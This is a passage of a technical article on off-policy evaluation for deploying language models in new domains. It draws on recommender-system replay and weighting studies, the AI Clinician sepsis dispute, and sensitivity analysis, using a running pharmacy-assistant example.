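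**Extrapolation** goes beyond the worst request in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test request the probability $p$ that it produces the behaviour, then study the highest values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$ the value $Q(n)$ exceeded by one request in $n$ follows

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)\approx A+B\log n$$

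They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests and extend it. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then $-\log Q$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 2.05 at 100,000 requests, so the riskiest of those should produce the behaviour about 13% of the time.

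When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this measure, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. To reduce computation, they measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword in most of these tests.

Angell and colleagues forecast the highest risk among $n$ new requests from the share $F(\tau)$ of tested requests with risk at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one new request exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The forecasts were accurate, but the tested and new requests came from a random split of 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets.

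Both forecasts assume that the tested and future requests come from the same distribution. A curve fitted to chat requests could forecast the worst of a million more chat requests, but the pharmacy would need a curve fitted to its own customers' questions.

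## What recommender systems have learned

Companies that recommend news, products or advertisements have used off-policy evaluation for more than a decade, and they have often been able to check its estimates against live A/B tests, in which each system gets a random share of real traffic. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, explain that their company, Criteo, wanted an alternative to A/B tests because a test usually runs for several weeks and engineers must first bring a prototype up to production standard. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual compromise as a funnel, in which offline estimates, which require few resources, remove most candidates and only a few go on to a live test. For the offline stage, the paper contributes a language model that chooses between two lists of recommendations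 on a user's behalf.

These companies have several advantages over the pharmacy. Their systems choose from a list of items, so the companies can log the exact probability of each choice. Clicks arrive quickly and cost nothing. The companies eventually deploy the best candidates and can then measure their true performance. But unlike a language-model team, they have to show people an item to learn how people respond to it.

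### Replay on randomised traffic

In 2009 Yahoo showed some visitors to its front page a news article picked uniformly at random from about 20. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used those logs to estimate the click rate under other selection rules. Its method, replay, keeps only the logged visits where the new rule would have picked the article the visitor saw. The estimate is the click rate among those visits.

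With $K$ articles, a random choice matches the new rule with probability $1/K$ for every visitor, so the kept visits are a fair sample. In importance weighting, a match has a weight of $K$ and a mismatch has a weight of zero. The effective sample size is therefore the number of matches, about 2 million of the 40 million events Yahoo collected over ten days.

Yahoo ran one rule live during the same ten days, and the rule's daily click rates closely matched the replay estimates. Live visitors often saw the same article several times, which could make them less likely to click, so for this comparison Li and colleagues counted one person's consecutive views of an article as a single visit.

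They then tested three rules that keep learning from clicks. Unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article onto the live page, so they checked whether the ratio of offline to live click rates was the same for different rules on the same day. Plotting one rule's daily ratios against another's gave a slope of 1.019 for two simple rules and 1.113 for a simple rule and a personalised one. If the second line passes through the origin, a comparison between those two rules would be off by about 11%, a large error for a company like Criteo, which usually looks for improvements of 1%.

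*Stageboost* (2026) still uses this idea to evaluate models that choose a message to show beside a product, such as how many times people have bought it. It estimates conversion rates from cases where a randomised experiment had shown the message the model would choose.

Replay can't match whole answers from a language model, because two long answers are almost never identical. It could work for choosing among a few system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. If the chat assistant picked one of five prompts at random for each request, a rule that chose prompts by kind of request would agree with the random pick in about 200 of 1,000 rated requests. This is a proposal, but the health coach that Ozolcer and Bae evaluated chose from a similarly small set of tools and styles.

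### Small random changes

Choosing what to display uniformly at random shows many people poor results. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and colleagues instead made small random changes to Bing's reserves, the settings that control which advertisements appear prominently above the search results. For each page, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases.

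They used 22 million result pages from five weeks to estimate how many ads and clicks, and how much revenue, other reserves would have produced. They weighted each page by its multiplier's probability density under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. They also ran a separate share of traffic with reserves about 18% lower, and its results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

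Their confidence intervals separate a shortage of data from a shortage of exploration. They set weights above a limit to zero, which gives a clipped average $\bar Y$. If outcomes lie between 0 and $M$ and the remaining weights average $\bar W$, the true value $Y$ satisfies

$$\bar Y\;\le\;Y\;\le\;\bar Y+M(1-\bar W)$$

More data of the same kind reduces the sampling noise that widens the interval at both ends. The gap $M(1-\bar W)$ comes from conditions that the old system rarely or never tried, so reducing it requires different data. The pharmacy's questions about prescription records left a gap of this kind, from 0.657 to 0.757.

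Bottou and colleagues narrowed the gap by weighting the ads users saw instead of the hidden scores that selected them, since users respond to the ads and not the scores. If the logged set of ads had a 22% chance of being shown under the old settings and a 34% chance under the new ones, its weight is 34/22, or about 1.5, whatever the exact scores were. For a language model that reasons before answering, the equivalent would be to weight the visible answer and ignore the reasoning. But the answer's probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical to compute.

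### Logging and exploration with a language model

A language-model team can store token probabilities, but these rarely help with long answers. It would be more useful to record the few choices made before the text is generated (the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and tools) and the probability of each. The team should also log anything that overrides the model, such as a filter that replaces an answer, because unlogged overrides complicate comparisons, as Yahoo's business rules did.

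A small randomised share of traffic then makes replay possible. The advertising system in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (2025) chose banners uniformly at random 5% of the time. Suppose the chat assistant split 5% of its requests evenly at random among four alternative prompts. Each prompt would get about 125 of every 10,000 conversations. If raters accepted 73% of one prompt's 125 answers, the standard error would be 0.04. Since ratings cost money, the team should select those 125 conversations for rating, because a random sample of 125 from all the traffic would contain only one or two of them.

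Randomised chat traffic helps with answer shift, but it doesn't show how pharmacists' standards differ. The pharmacy also can't give customers dosing advice at random. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in advertising, where some policies aren't worth exploring because they are known to attract fraud. The pharmacy could generate several versions of each answer offline and have raters judge them all. This exposes no customers to bad advice, but it doesn't show how customers would respond, for example by asking a follow-up question.

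### Weights on features of an answer

When a recommender has thousands of items, most logs contain few examples of any particular one. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, mention language models among the applications that this problem blocks. They describe each action by an embedding $e$, such as a product's category, and weight it by how often each policy produces that embedding. In the notation used here,

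$$w(x,e)=\frac{p(e\mid x,\pi)}{p(e\mid x,\pi_0)},\qquad \sum_e p(e\mid x,\pi_0)\,w(x,e)\,r(x,e)=\sum_e p(e\mid x,\pi)\,r(x,e)$$

The right-hand side equals the new policy's average rating if the old policy can produce every embedding that the new one can, and if the action affects the rating only through its embedding (the "no direct effect" condition). In simulations with 10,000 records, ordinary weighting had 1.38 times the mean squared error of embedding-based weighting when there were 10 actions, and 12.38 times when there were 5,000.

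In the dosing example, the embedding could record only whether an answer includes a warning. The weights of 3.5 and 0.375 would then apply regardless of the answer's wording or length. The team could estimate them without token probabilities, by sampling answers from both models and counting the warnings.

The estimate is biased if warnings differ in quality. Suppose half of the old model's warnings state the maximum dose and half are vague, and raters accept all answers with the first kind and 80% with the second. The average for answers with a warning is still 90%. If 90% of the new model's warnings are vague, its true acceptance rate on dosing questions is 0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.694, but the weighted estimate remains 0.75. The bias formula that Saito and Joachims derive accounts for the difference:

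$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{y<y'}\pi_0(y\mid x,e)\,\pi_0(y'\mid x,e)\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big(W(x,y')-W(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

The sum covers each pair of answers once, and the average is over the old model's requests and embeddings. The true weight is 0.7 for answers with a specific warning and 6.3 for answers with a vague one. Only the 20% of old answers that contain a warning contribute to the bias, which is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 5.6 = 0.056.

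A more detailed embedding would reduce this bias but make the weights more variable. In a simulation with 20 features, hiding four gave the lowest error, even though the hidden features affected the outcome. On data from a fashion retailer, a version with automatic feature selection beat ordinary weighting in about 80% of runs. When the method used all the features, the two performed about equally well.

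*Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses the internal embeddings of a trained reward model and reports better results than with predefined embeddings. A language-model team could try the same, but a reward model that ignores warnings might give nearly the same embedding to an answer with a warning and one without. OTROPE is a related published method for language models.

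### Slates

A page of search results is a slate, meaning several items chosen together. Five results chosen from eight can form 6,720 ordered lists, so a new system will often choose a list that the logs don't contain. In *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016), Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues assume that the value of a page is the sum of separate contributions from its positions. If the old policy filled the $\ell$ positions independently, the weight becomes

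$$1+\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}(\rho_j-1)$$

where $\rho_j$ is how many times as likely the new policy is to put that item in position $j$. With five positions and a ratio of 2 in each, the weight is 6, compared with 32 for the product of the ratios. The sum works because each $\rho_j-1$ averages zero under the old policy. The terms for other positions therefore cancel, and each contribution keeps only its own ratio.

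The data requirement then grows with the number of positions times the number of items, rather than exponentially with the number of positions. Swaminathan and colleagues tested a general version on 22,000 search-engine records covering 77 queries. It was consistently more accurate than ordinary weighting, and more accurate than predicted outcomes once the sample was moderately large, even though neither measure of user satisfaction was exactly a sum.

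If we treat the parts of a dosing answer as positions, their contributions may not add up. Suppose raters accept an answer only if it has both the right dose and a warning. The old model includes each part in half of its answers, independently of the other. The new model always includes both, so its acceptance rate is 1. A quarter of the old answers have both parts and get a weight of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the estimate for the new model is only 0.75. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) raises the same problem for recommendations, where the item in one position affects responses to others, though tokens interact even more strongly.

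### Choosing an estimator

*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released data for comparing estimators on real traffic. For seven days in 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN switched at random between two policies. One chose items uniformly at random, and the other, Thompson sampling, favoured items that seemed likely to get clicks. The data include about 26 million recommendations and the probability of each choice. Researchers can use one policy's log to estimate the other's click rate, then compare the estimate with the observed rate.

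The table shows typical errors, in clicks per 100,000 recommendations, when estimating the uniform policy's click rate. "Shrunken" is the doubly robust estimator with the smooth shrinkage described earlier.

| Items | True click rate | Direct, 10,000 records | Shrunken, 10,000 records | Direct, 300,000 records | Shrunken, 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 350 | 80 | 77 | 103 | 32 |
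| Men's | 510 | 304 | 373 | 77 | 46 |
| Women's | 480 | 267 | 305 | 82 | 56 |

The direct method was the most accurate of seven estimators for men's and women's items with 10,000 records, and the shrunken estimator was the most accurate for all three sets of items with 300,000. With the smaller sample, even the best estimate for men's items was typically off by 60% of the true click rate. Those 10,000 records contain fewer than 100 clicks. Human ratings of answers are more informative per example than click records when both good and bad ratings are common.

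The best estimator can also depend on what the team measures, as Saito and Udagawa found in a study of coupons on an online content service (*Data-Driven Off-Policy Estimator Selection*, 2021). Ordinary cross-validation can't identify the best one, because measuring an estimator's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem (*Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2020).

Its method, SLOPE, orders estimators from the least biased and noisiest to the most biased and least noisy. It puts an interval around each estimate, moves down the list as long as all the intervals so far share a value, and picks the last estimator that meets this condition. With 1,000 ratings in the pharmacy example and intervals of two standard errors, full weights give 0.73 ± 0.054 and weights capped at 3 give 0.77 ± 0.042. The intervals overlap, so SLOPE would pick the capped weights, although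 the cap makes the estimate worse. SLOPE can detect only biases that are large compared with the noise.

*Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) compares estimators of different types using logged data. Its method splits the log so that the ratio of choice probabilities between the two parts is close to the true ratio between the new and old policies, then tests how well each estimator predicts one part's results from the other. A simpler approach treats one old policy as if it were the new one and checks which estimator best predicts its results, but this can mislead when the new policy is unlike any old one.

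The selection method was tested on three coupon policies, with 40,985 records and 21 estimators. The mean squared error of the estimator it chose averaged 1.7 to 2.9 times that of the best one, compared with 2.8 to 4.6 times for the simple approach. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the estimators was at most 0.34, so the choice remained unreliable. *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024) instead trains a model to choose the estimator.

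The pharmacy team could hold out 100 chat ratings in the pharmacy's proportions and see which estimator best predicts their average from the other 900. But that average would have a standard error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the 0.05 difference between the doubly robust estimate and prediction-powered inference. The test would also hold out 30 of the 50 dosing ratings, and it could not detect a rating shift.

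### Checking forecasts against live results

Gilotte and colleagues compared offline estimates with 39 live tests at Criteo covering hundreds of billions of recommendations. To detect a 1% improvement in one typical test, they had to cap the weights below about 100 to control the noise, but above about $10^{23}$ to guarantee a small enough bias. They set the cap at 100 and tried several ways to correct the bias.

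| Estimator | Correlation with live results | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 64% |
| Capped and normalised over all data | 0.24 | 33% |
| Normalised within groups with similar predicted click rates | 0.36 | 28% |
| Normalised separately for each context | 0.49 | 16% |

Capping reduces the weight of the choices that a new system makes much more often than the old one, so it tends to underestimate improvements. Normalising the weights across all customers together fails when the cap affects one group more than another. Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which 10% of customers are registered. The new system raises the average reward from 10 to 12 for them and leaves it at 1 for everyone else, raising the overall average from 1.9 to 2.1. If capping removes 30% of the registered customers' weight, the normalised estimate is (0.07 × 12 + 0.90 × 1) / 0.97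 = 1.8, which looks like a decline from 1.9.

Normalising within each group gives the correct value, 2.1. A language-model team that caps answer weights could likewise normalise them within each kind of request, then combine the results according to each kind's share of requests in the target domain.

Even at the best correlation, 0.49, the offline estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation in live results. The textbook chapter *Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that the correlation is often weak or missing, although companies still use offline tests to shortlist candidates. Criteo considers a missed improvement worse than a false positive, because the live test catches false positives. If the pharmacy launched on the estimate alone, a false positive would reach customers, so the pharmacy should require stronger evidence before a launch than Criteo does before a live test.

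Recent reports are also mixed. In *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*, new banner policies beat the old one by 0.5% to 1% in live tests, but live performance did not match the weighted offline estimates. The paper suggests that small effects of the banner sequence may explain the mismatch. *Beyond IPS* (2026) evaluated six policies for ranking advertisements, each with a live result. The estimated click rates of the top two differed by 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 subsamples, so the paper recommends testing these candidates live.

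Off-policy methods can also improve the live test. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) shows that using the similarities between two policies makes the comparison more precise. This could help a pharmacy pilot comparing two versions of the assistant that usually agree on when to refer customers to a pharmacist.

A language-model team could keep a similar record by writing down each estimate, its interval and the overlap diagnostics before a launch, then collecting human ratings from the new domain. OpenAI published registered forecasts of this kind for GPT-5.4, although a language model graded the outcomes. A useful record takes time to build. Even with 39 tests, Criteo's best correlation was uncertain by about ±0.13, and a team with three launches a year would need 13 years to collect as many. Separate forecasts for each kind of request would add data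 faster, though errors within one launch are likely to be related.

A record of only launched models would also omit good candidates that the estimates wrongly rejected. To find those mistakes, the team could pay for ratings of some rejected models' answers without showing the answers to customers.

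## What clinical off-policy evaluation has learned

A treatment policy is a rule that picks a treatment for each patient at each stage. Hospitals can't test new policies as freely as recommender companies can, because a bad treatment policy can kill people. Researchers therefore usually judge a new policy from the records of patients whose doctors chose the treatments themselves. Those records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. Doctors also tend to give the sickest patients the most aggressive care, so a good treatment can look harmful if the records don't capture how sick each patient was, a problem called confounding.

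Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, suggest asking whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate actually depends on, and whether the policy will behave as intended once it is in use. They warn that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if treatment standards change.

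### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned doses from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. It sorted each four-hour block of a patient's record into one of 750 states and each pair of doses into one of 25 actions. It counted how often each action led from one state to another and calculated which actions gave the best predicted survival.

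The team scored survival as +100 and death as −100. They estimated how patients would have fared under the new policy by using normalised importance weights for whole stays. On records from 128 other hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

Three of the system's developers, including Komorowski, also contributed to a critical study of such estimates. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a similar policy from 19,275 sepsis patients in the same Boston database and tested it on a held-out fifth. If a policy recommends only one action in each situation, any patient whose doctors chose differently even once gets a weight of zero in the estimate.

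| Policy | Patients with a nonzero weight | Average stay, in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 |
| Doctors' commonest action in each state | 167 | 6 |
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |

Gottesman and colleagues call the middle column the effective sample size. The formula used for the pharmacy would give a lower number, because the remaining weights are unequal. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, less than a third of the average.

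Whether the learned policy appeared better than the doctors depended on the estimator. Unnormalised weighting gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A model-based estimate put the learned policy at about 70, although saving every patient would give only about 50 unless stays also became much shorter. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors under the normalised doubly robust estimator. It had no clear advantage under normalised weighting without a model, which ranked never treating anyone as the best policy. The estimate for that policy used only patients who received neither drug, who were the least sick.

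The policy also depended on how the patient records were grouped into states. With 100 states, rerunning the clustering from a different random start produced policies that agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

The 2018 paper had also reported that mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will show this pattern. A language-model team could make the same mistake by concluding that a new model is better because old answers resembling its own earned higher ratings. The two models may agree most on easy questions.

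### The dispute

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a zero-drug policy also usually scored higher than the doctors in the original results. They argue that the weighting largely leaves hard cases out of the AI policy's estimate. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it barely affects the AI policy's estimate if that policy would have treated the patient differently.

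They also rebuilt the method with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. The learned policy again scored better in the estimate, but it recommended no treatment for one patient through several hours of low blood pressure.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply that this reconstruction used a different model and a small, sicker group of patients, and that one patient proves little. They agree that the zero-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but deny that the AI policy benefits in the same way, since the AI policy recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

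That last figure doesn't establish overlap for whole stays. Even if doctors chose the recommended action half the time at every step, they would match it on all 13 steps for only one patient in 8,192. The 2018 analysis avoided weights of zero by letting the policy choose other actions 1% of the time, but each mismatch still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 100 or more. The estimate for a policy that uses more drugs can still come from unusually short stays, as it did in the 2018 critique.

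Komorowski and colleagues also simulated patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. The close match is good evidence that their model reproduces ordinary care, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for treatments that doctors rarely chose. Both sides agree that the system was not ready to treat patients, and Komorowski and colleagues call it a proof of concept that needs prospective trials.

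### What later studies found

Few clinical reinforcement learning policies have reached a trial. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026. Three tested their policies prospectively on people, two used a simulated environment, and 45 used only old records.

The AI Clinician's developers have planned studies in intensive-care units. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* is a passive evaluation, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* entry lists a real-time study as not yet enrolling. According to MedPath, clinicians in the second study will record whether each suggested dose seems appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. These ratings measure agreement with clinicians, not patient survival.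 A pharmacy could copy the design by having pharmacists rate the assistant's answers to live questions before customers see them.

Frost and colleagues also tested the effect of grouping records into fixed time blocks, as 43 of the 50 studies did. In real records of insulin infusions, grouping made over 70% of the glucose readings that prompted a dose change within the same block look like results of that change. They then trained policies on simulated patients with diabetes, where they could measure true performance. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had generated the data, but estimates from the block data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Estimates from the original timings were fairly accurate. In sepsis records, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) found that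 steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results.

The estimates in that simulation came from fitted Q-evaluation, a direct method for sequences that trains a model to predict a policy's future outcomes. Researchers often use it when the weights collapse. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that one learned policy had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 patients, because a single patient held almost all the weight, and notes that this number doesn't measure the reliability of fitted Q-evaluation. Direct methods have their own biases, which weight diagnostics don't detect.

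*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compares a learned policy with doctors' decisions using data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The effective sample size was 0.21%, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation, and in one version of the analysis the learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0101 ($p=0.0002$). The outcome score mostly measured disability after three months, which depends heavily on the severity of the stroke. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition at admission, the advantage fell to 0.0025 ($p=0.29$). The subtraction could also remove about 27% of a real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain the 75% fall.

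Language-model logs have the same problem if a service sends its hardest questions to its largest model, because that model's low ratings would partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. The team can easily fix this by running the largest model and a smaller one on the same requests, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to their original condition to try a second treatment.

### Checking what drives an estimate

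Reporting the effective sample size and comparing the result with simple policies both take little work. The pharmacy team could run its estimator on the old model, whose average rating it knows, and on a rule that answers every question with "please ask a pharmacist". If the old logs contain such referrals mainly where they were appropriate, weighting could make the rule look excellent, just as a policy of never treating patients looked best for sepsis.

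Gottesman and colleagues advise evaluating only policies close to what doctors already do. A language-model team needs this limit when it reweights old answers, but not when it can generate new answers and have people rate them.

**Reviewing influential cases** brings in expert judgment where it matters most. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) proposes showing experts the recorded steps that affect the estimate most. For a normalised weighted average $\hat V$, removing example $i$ changes the estimate by

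$$\hat V_{-i}-\hat V=\frac{w_i\,(\hat V-r_i)}{\sum_j w_j-w_i}$$

In the running example, removing one rejected dosing answer raises the estimate by 6 × 0.73 / 994, or 0.0044, while removing one rejected everyday answer raises it by 0.0002. A pharmacist could read all 25 or so rejected dosing answers in an afternoon. If chat raters had rejected five of them by mistake, correcting those ratings would raise the estimate by 0.03.

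Heavily weighted answers on which the judge and the rater disagree have the most influence on the doubly robust estimate. Only about ten of the 50 dosing answers meet both conditions.

A counterfactual annotation is an expert's guess about what would have happened under a different action. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) combines these guesses with recorded outcomes. The method splits each recorded case's weight between the actual action and the annotated ones. The denominator of the importance ratio is then how often an action appears in the combined data, instead of how often the old policy chose it.

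In the earlier dosing example, the old model adds a warning 20% of the time and the new one 70%. If an expert annotates the missing version of every answer and each version gets half the weight, answers with and without a warning each make up half of the combined data. The ratios are then 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 with a warning and 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 without, instead of 3.5 and 0.375. If the annotations are accurate, the estimate is still 0.75.

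Wrong annotations bias the estimate. If the expert overrates imagined warnings by 10 points, the error affects the 80% of cases that had no warning, and the estimate is too high by 0.80 × 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.10 = 0.056. A language-model team can avoid this error when measuring the quality of an answer by generating the other version and having someone rate it, but it still has to imagine what a customer would have asked or done next.

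### Moving trials and prediction models to new populations

Medical researchers also apply results from one population to another. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) distinguishes a prediction model's generalisability from its transportability. Applying a model developed on Manchester's hospital patients to all UK hospital patients tests its generalisability, because the second group contains the first, while applying it to people who visit their family doctor tests its transportability, because the groups are separate. Moving from chat users to pharmacy customers is closer to a test of transportability.

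A model that performs well where it was developed may perform poorly elsewhere. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the Epic Sepsis Model was already widely used when an independent validation found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) estimates a model's error in a population where patients' characteristics are available but outcomes are not. The pharmacy is in the same situation, with the judge as the prediction model. The paper introduces the term "prediction error modifier" for a characteristic that changes how large the model's errors are. The kind of request is a prediction error modifier for the judge, which disagrees with raters on 3.8% of everyday answers, 6.6% of technical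 ones and 21% of dosing ones. The judge therefore disagrees with raters about twice as often at the pharmacy as on chat.

The team therefore has to record, in both domains, every characteristic that affects the ratings or the judge's errors and whose distribution differs between the domains. Clinical researchers can't recover a characteristic that a trial failed to measure, but a language-model team can usually label its stored conversations again, provided it kept the full text.

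Trials usually estimate the difference between two treatments, which can be easier to transport than an average outcome. If pharmacists are 10 points stricter than chat raters about both models' dosing answers, each model's average falls by three points but the difference between the models stays the same.

### Sensitivity analysis for rating shift

No amount of recorded detail rules out a rating shift, in which the same answer earns a different rating in the new domain. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, deal with a similar doubt about trials by specifying how far outcomes in the target might differ from those of similar people in the trial, then recomputing the result. For the pharmacy, let $u(x)$ be the source raters' average rating of the model's answers to request $x$ minus the pharmacists' average.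 Then

$$V=\sum_x q(x)\,r_S(x)-\sum_x q(x)\,u(x)$$

The first term is the usual estimate of 0.73. If only dosing ratings shift, and pharmacists' acceptance rate for those answers is lower by $\delta$, then $V=0.73-0.30\,\delta$. A team that thinks $\delta$ could be between 0 and 10 percentage points should report a range of 0.70 to 0.73.

To find the shift that would reverse a release decision, set $V$ equal to the launch threshold $b$ and solve for $\delta$:

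$$\delta^*=\frac{0.73-b}{0.30}$$

A cautious team would replace 0.73 with the lower end of its confidence interval, which is 0.689 given the doubly robust standard error of 0.021.

| Launch threshold | Fall in dosing acceptance that brings the estimate to the threshold | Fall that brings the lower limit to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 points | Already below |
| 0.65 | 27 points | 13 points |
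| 0.60 | 43 points | 30 points |
| 0.55 | Impossible | 46 points |

The last threshold is safe from the point estimate's side because $V$ would still be 0.58 if pharmacists rejected every dosing answer.

Pharmacists may also apply stricter standards to requests other than dosing questions. Technical questions make up half of the pharmacy's requests, so a six-point fall in their acceptance rate would also bring the estimate to 0.70, as would a fall of only three points across all kinds of request. It can be more natural to assume that pharmacists lower the odds of acceptance by the same factor for every kind, which also keeps the rates between 0% and 100%. Halving the odds gives acceptance rates of 82%, 67% and 33% and an estimate of 0.60. Reducing the odds by about 15% is enough to bring the estimate to 0.70.

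Showing the result over a range of shifts is more useful than picking one, and *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) develops this approach for trials. The calculation can be noisy, though. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimated a sepsis policy's worst possible value in a simulator at three increasing levels of allowed departure from the data. One estimator gave 0.53, 0.52 and 0.34, and another gave 0.39, 0.53 and 0.29. The second estimator's rise from 0.39 to 0.53 must be estimation error, because the true worst case can't improve when more departures are allowed.

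A sensitivity analysis also addresses only the kind of error it models. Rhee calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to account for a result. The apparent improvement of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.4, which looks very robust. But the error came from stroke severity, which the registry had recorded and the outcome score reflected. Rhee's version also divides the improvement by its standard error, so a larger registry could raise the E-value without reducing confounding.

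### How many target ratings would test the assumption

A small number of ratings by pharmacists can replace a guess about $\delta$ with a measurement. The cleanest design has a pharmacist and a chat rater judge the same dosing answers and averages the differences. To detect an average difference of $\delta$ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.8\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

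answers, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With $s=0.3$, about 70 answers detect a change of 0.10, and about 280 detect a change of 0.05. A standard deviation of 0.3 is realistic for pass or fail ratings if the pharmacist rejects an extra 10% of the answers and otherwise agrees with the chat rater.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of ratings needed. If pharmacists rated separate answers and the team compared their acceptance rate with the chat rate of 50%, $s$ would be 0.5. Detecting a 10-point change would then take about 200 ratings, even if the chat rate were known exactly. The chat rate is estimated from only 50 ratings and has a standard error of seven points.

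The source data contain too few dosing answers for a paired check with 70, but the team can have the model answer more of the pharmacy's dosing questions and send each answer to both kinds of rater. The team should select dosing questions specifically, because a random sample would need about 230 requests to include 70 of them. Clinical researchers can't collect extra outcomes this way, because nobody can rerun a patient's stay.

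The ratings should come from several pharmacists, because experts don't always share a standard and the check may otherwise measure one person's habits. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* acknowledges that sepsis treatment arguably has no ground truth. In that study, an independent panel of specialists validated which recommendations counted as unsafe.

With 70 pairs, the 95% interval for the shift is about seven points either side of the measured value, so the team should subtract the measured shift from the estimate whether or not the shift is statistically significant. If pharmacists are 10 points stricter, the pharmacy estimate becomes 0.70, and its standard error rises only from 0.021 to 0.024, because dosing makes up 30% of the requests.
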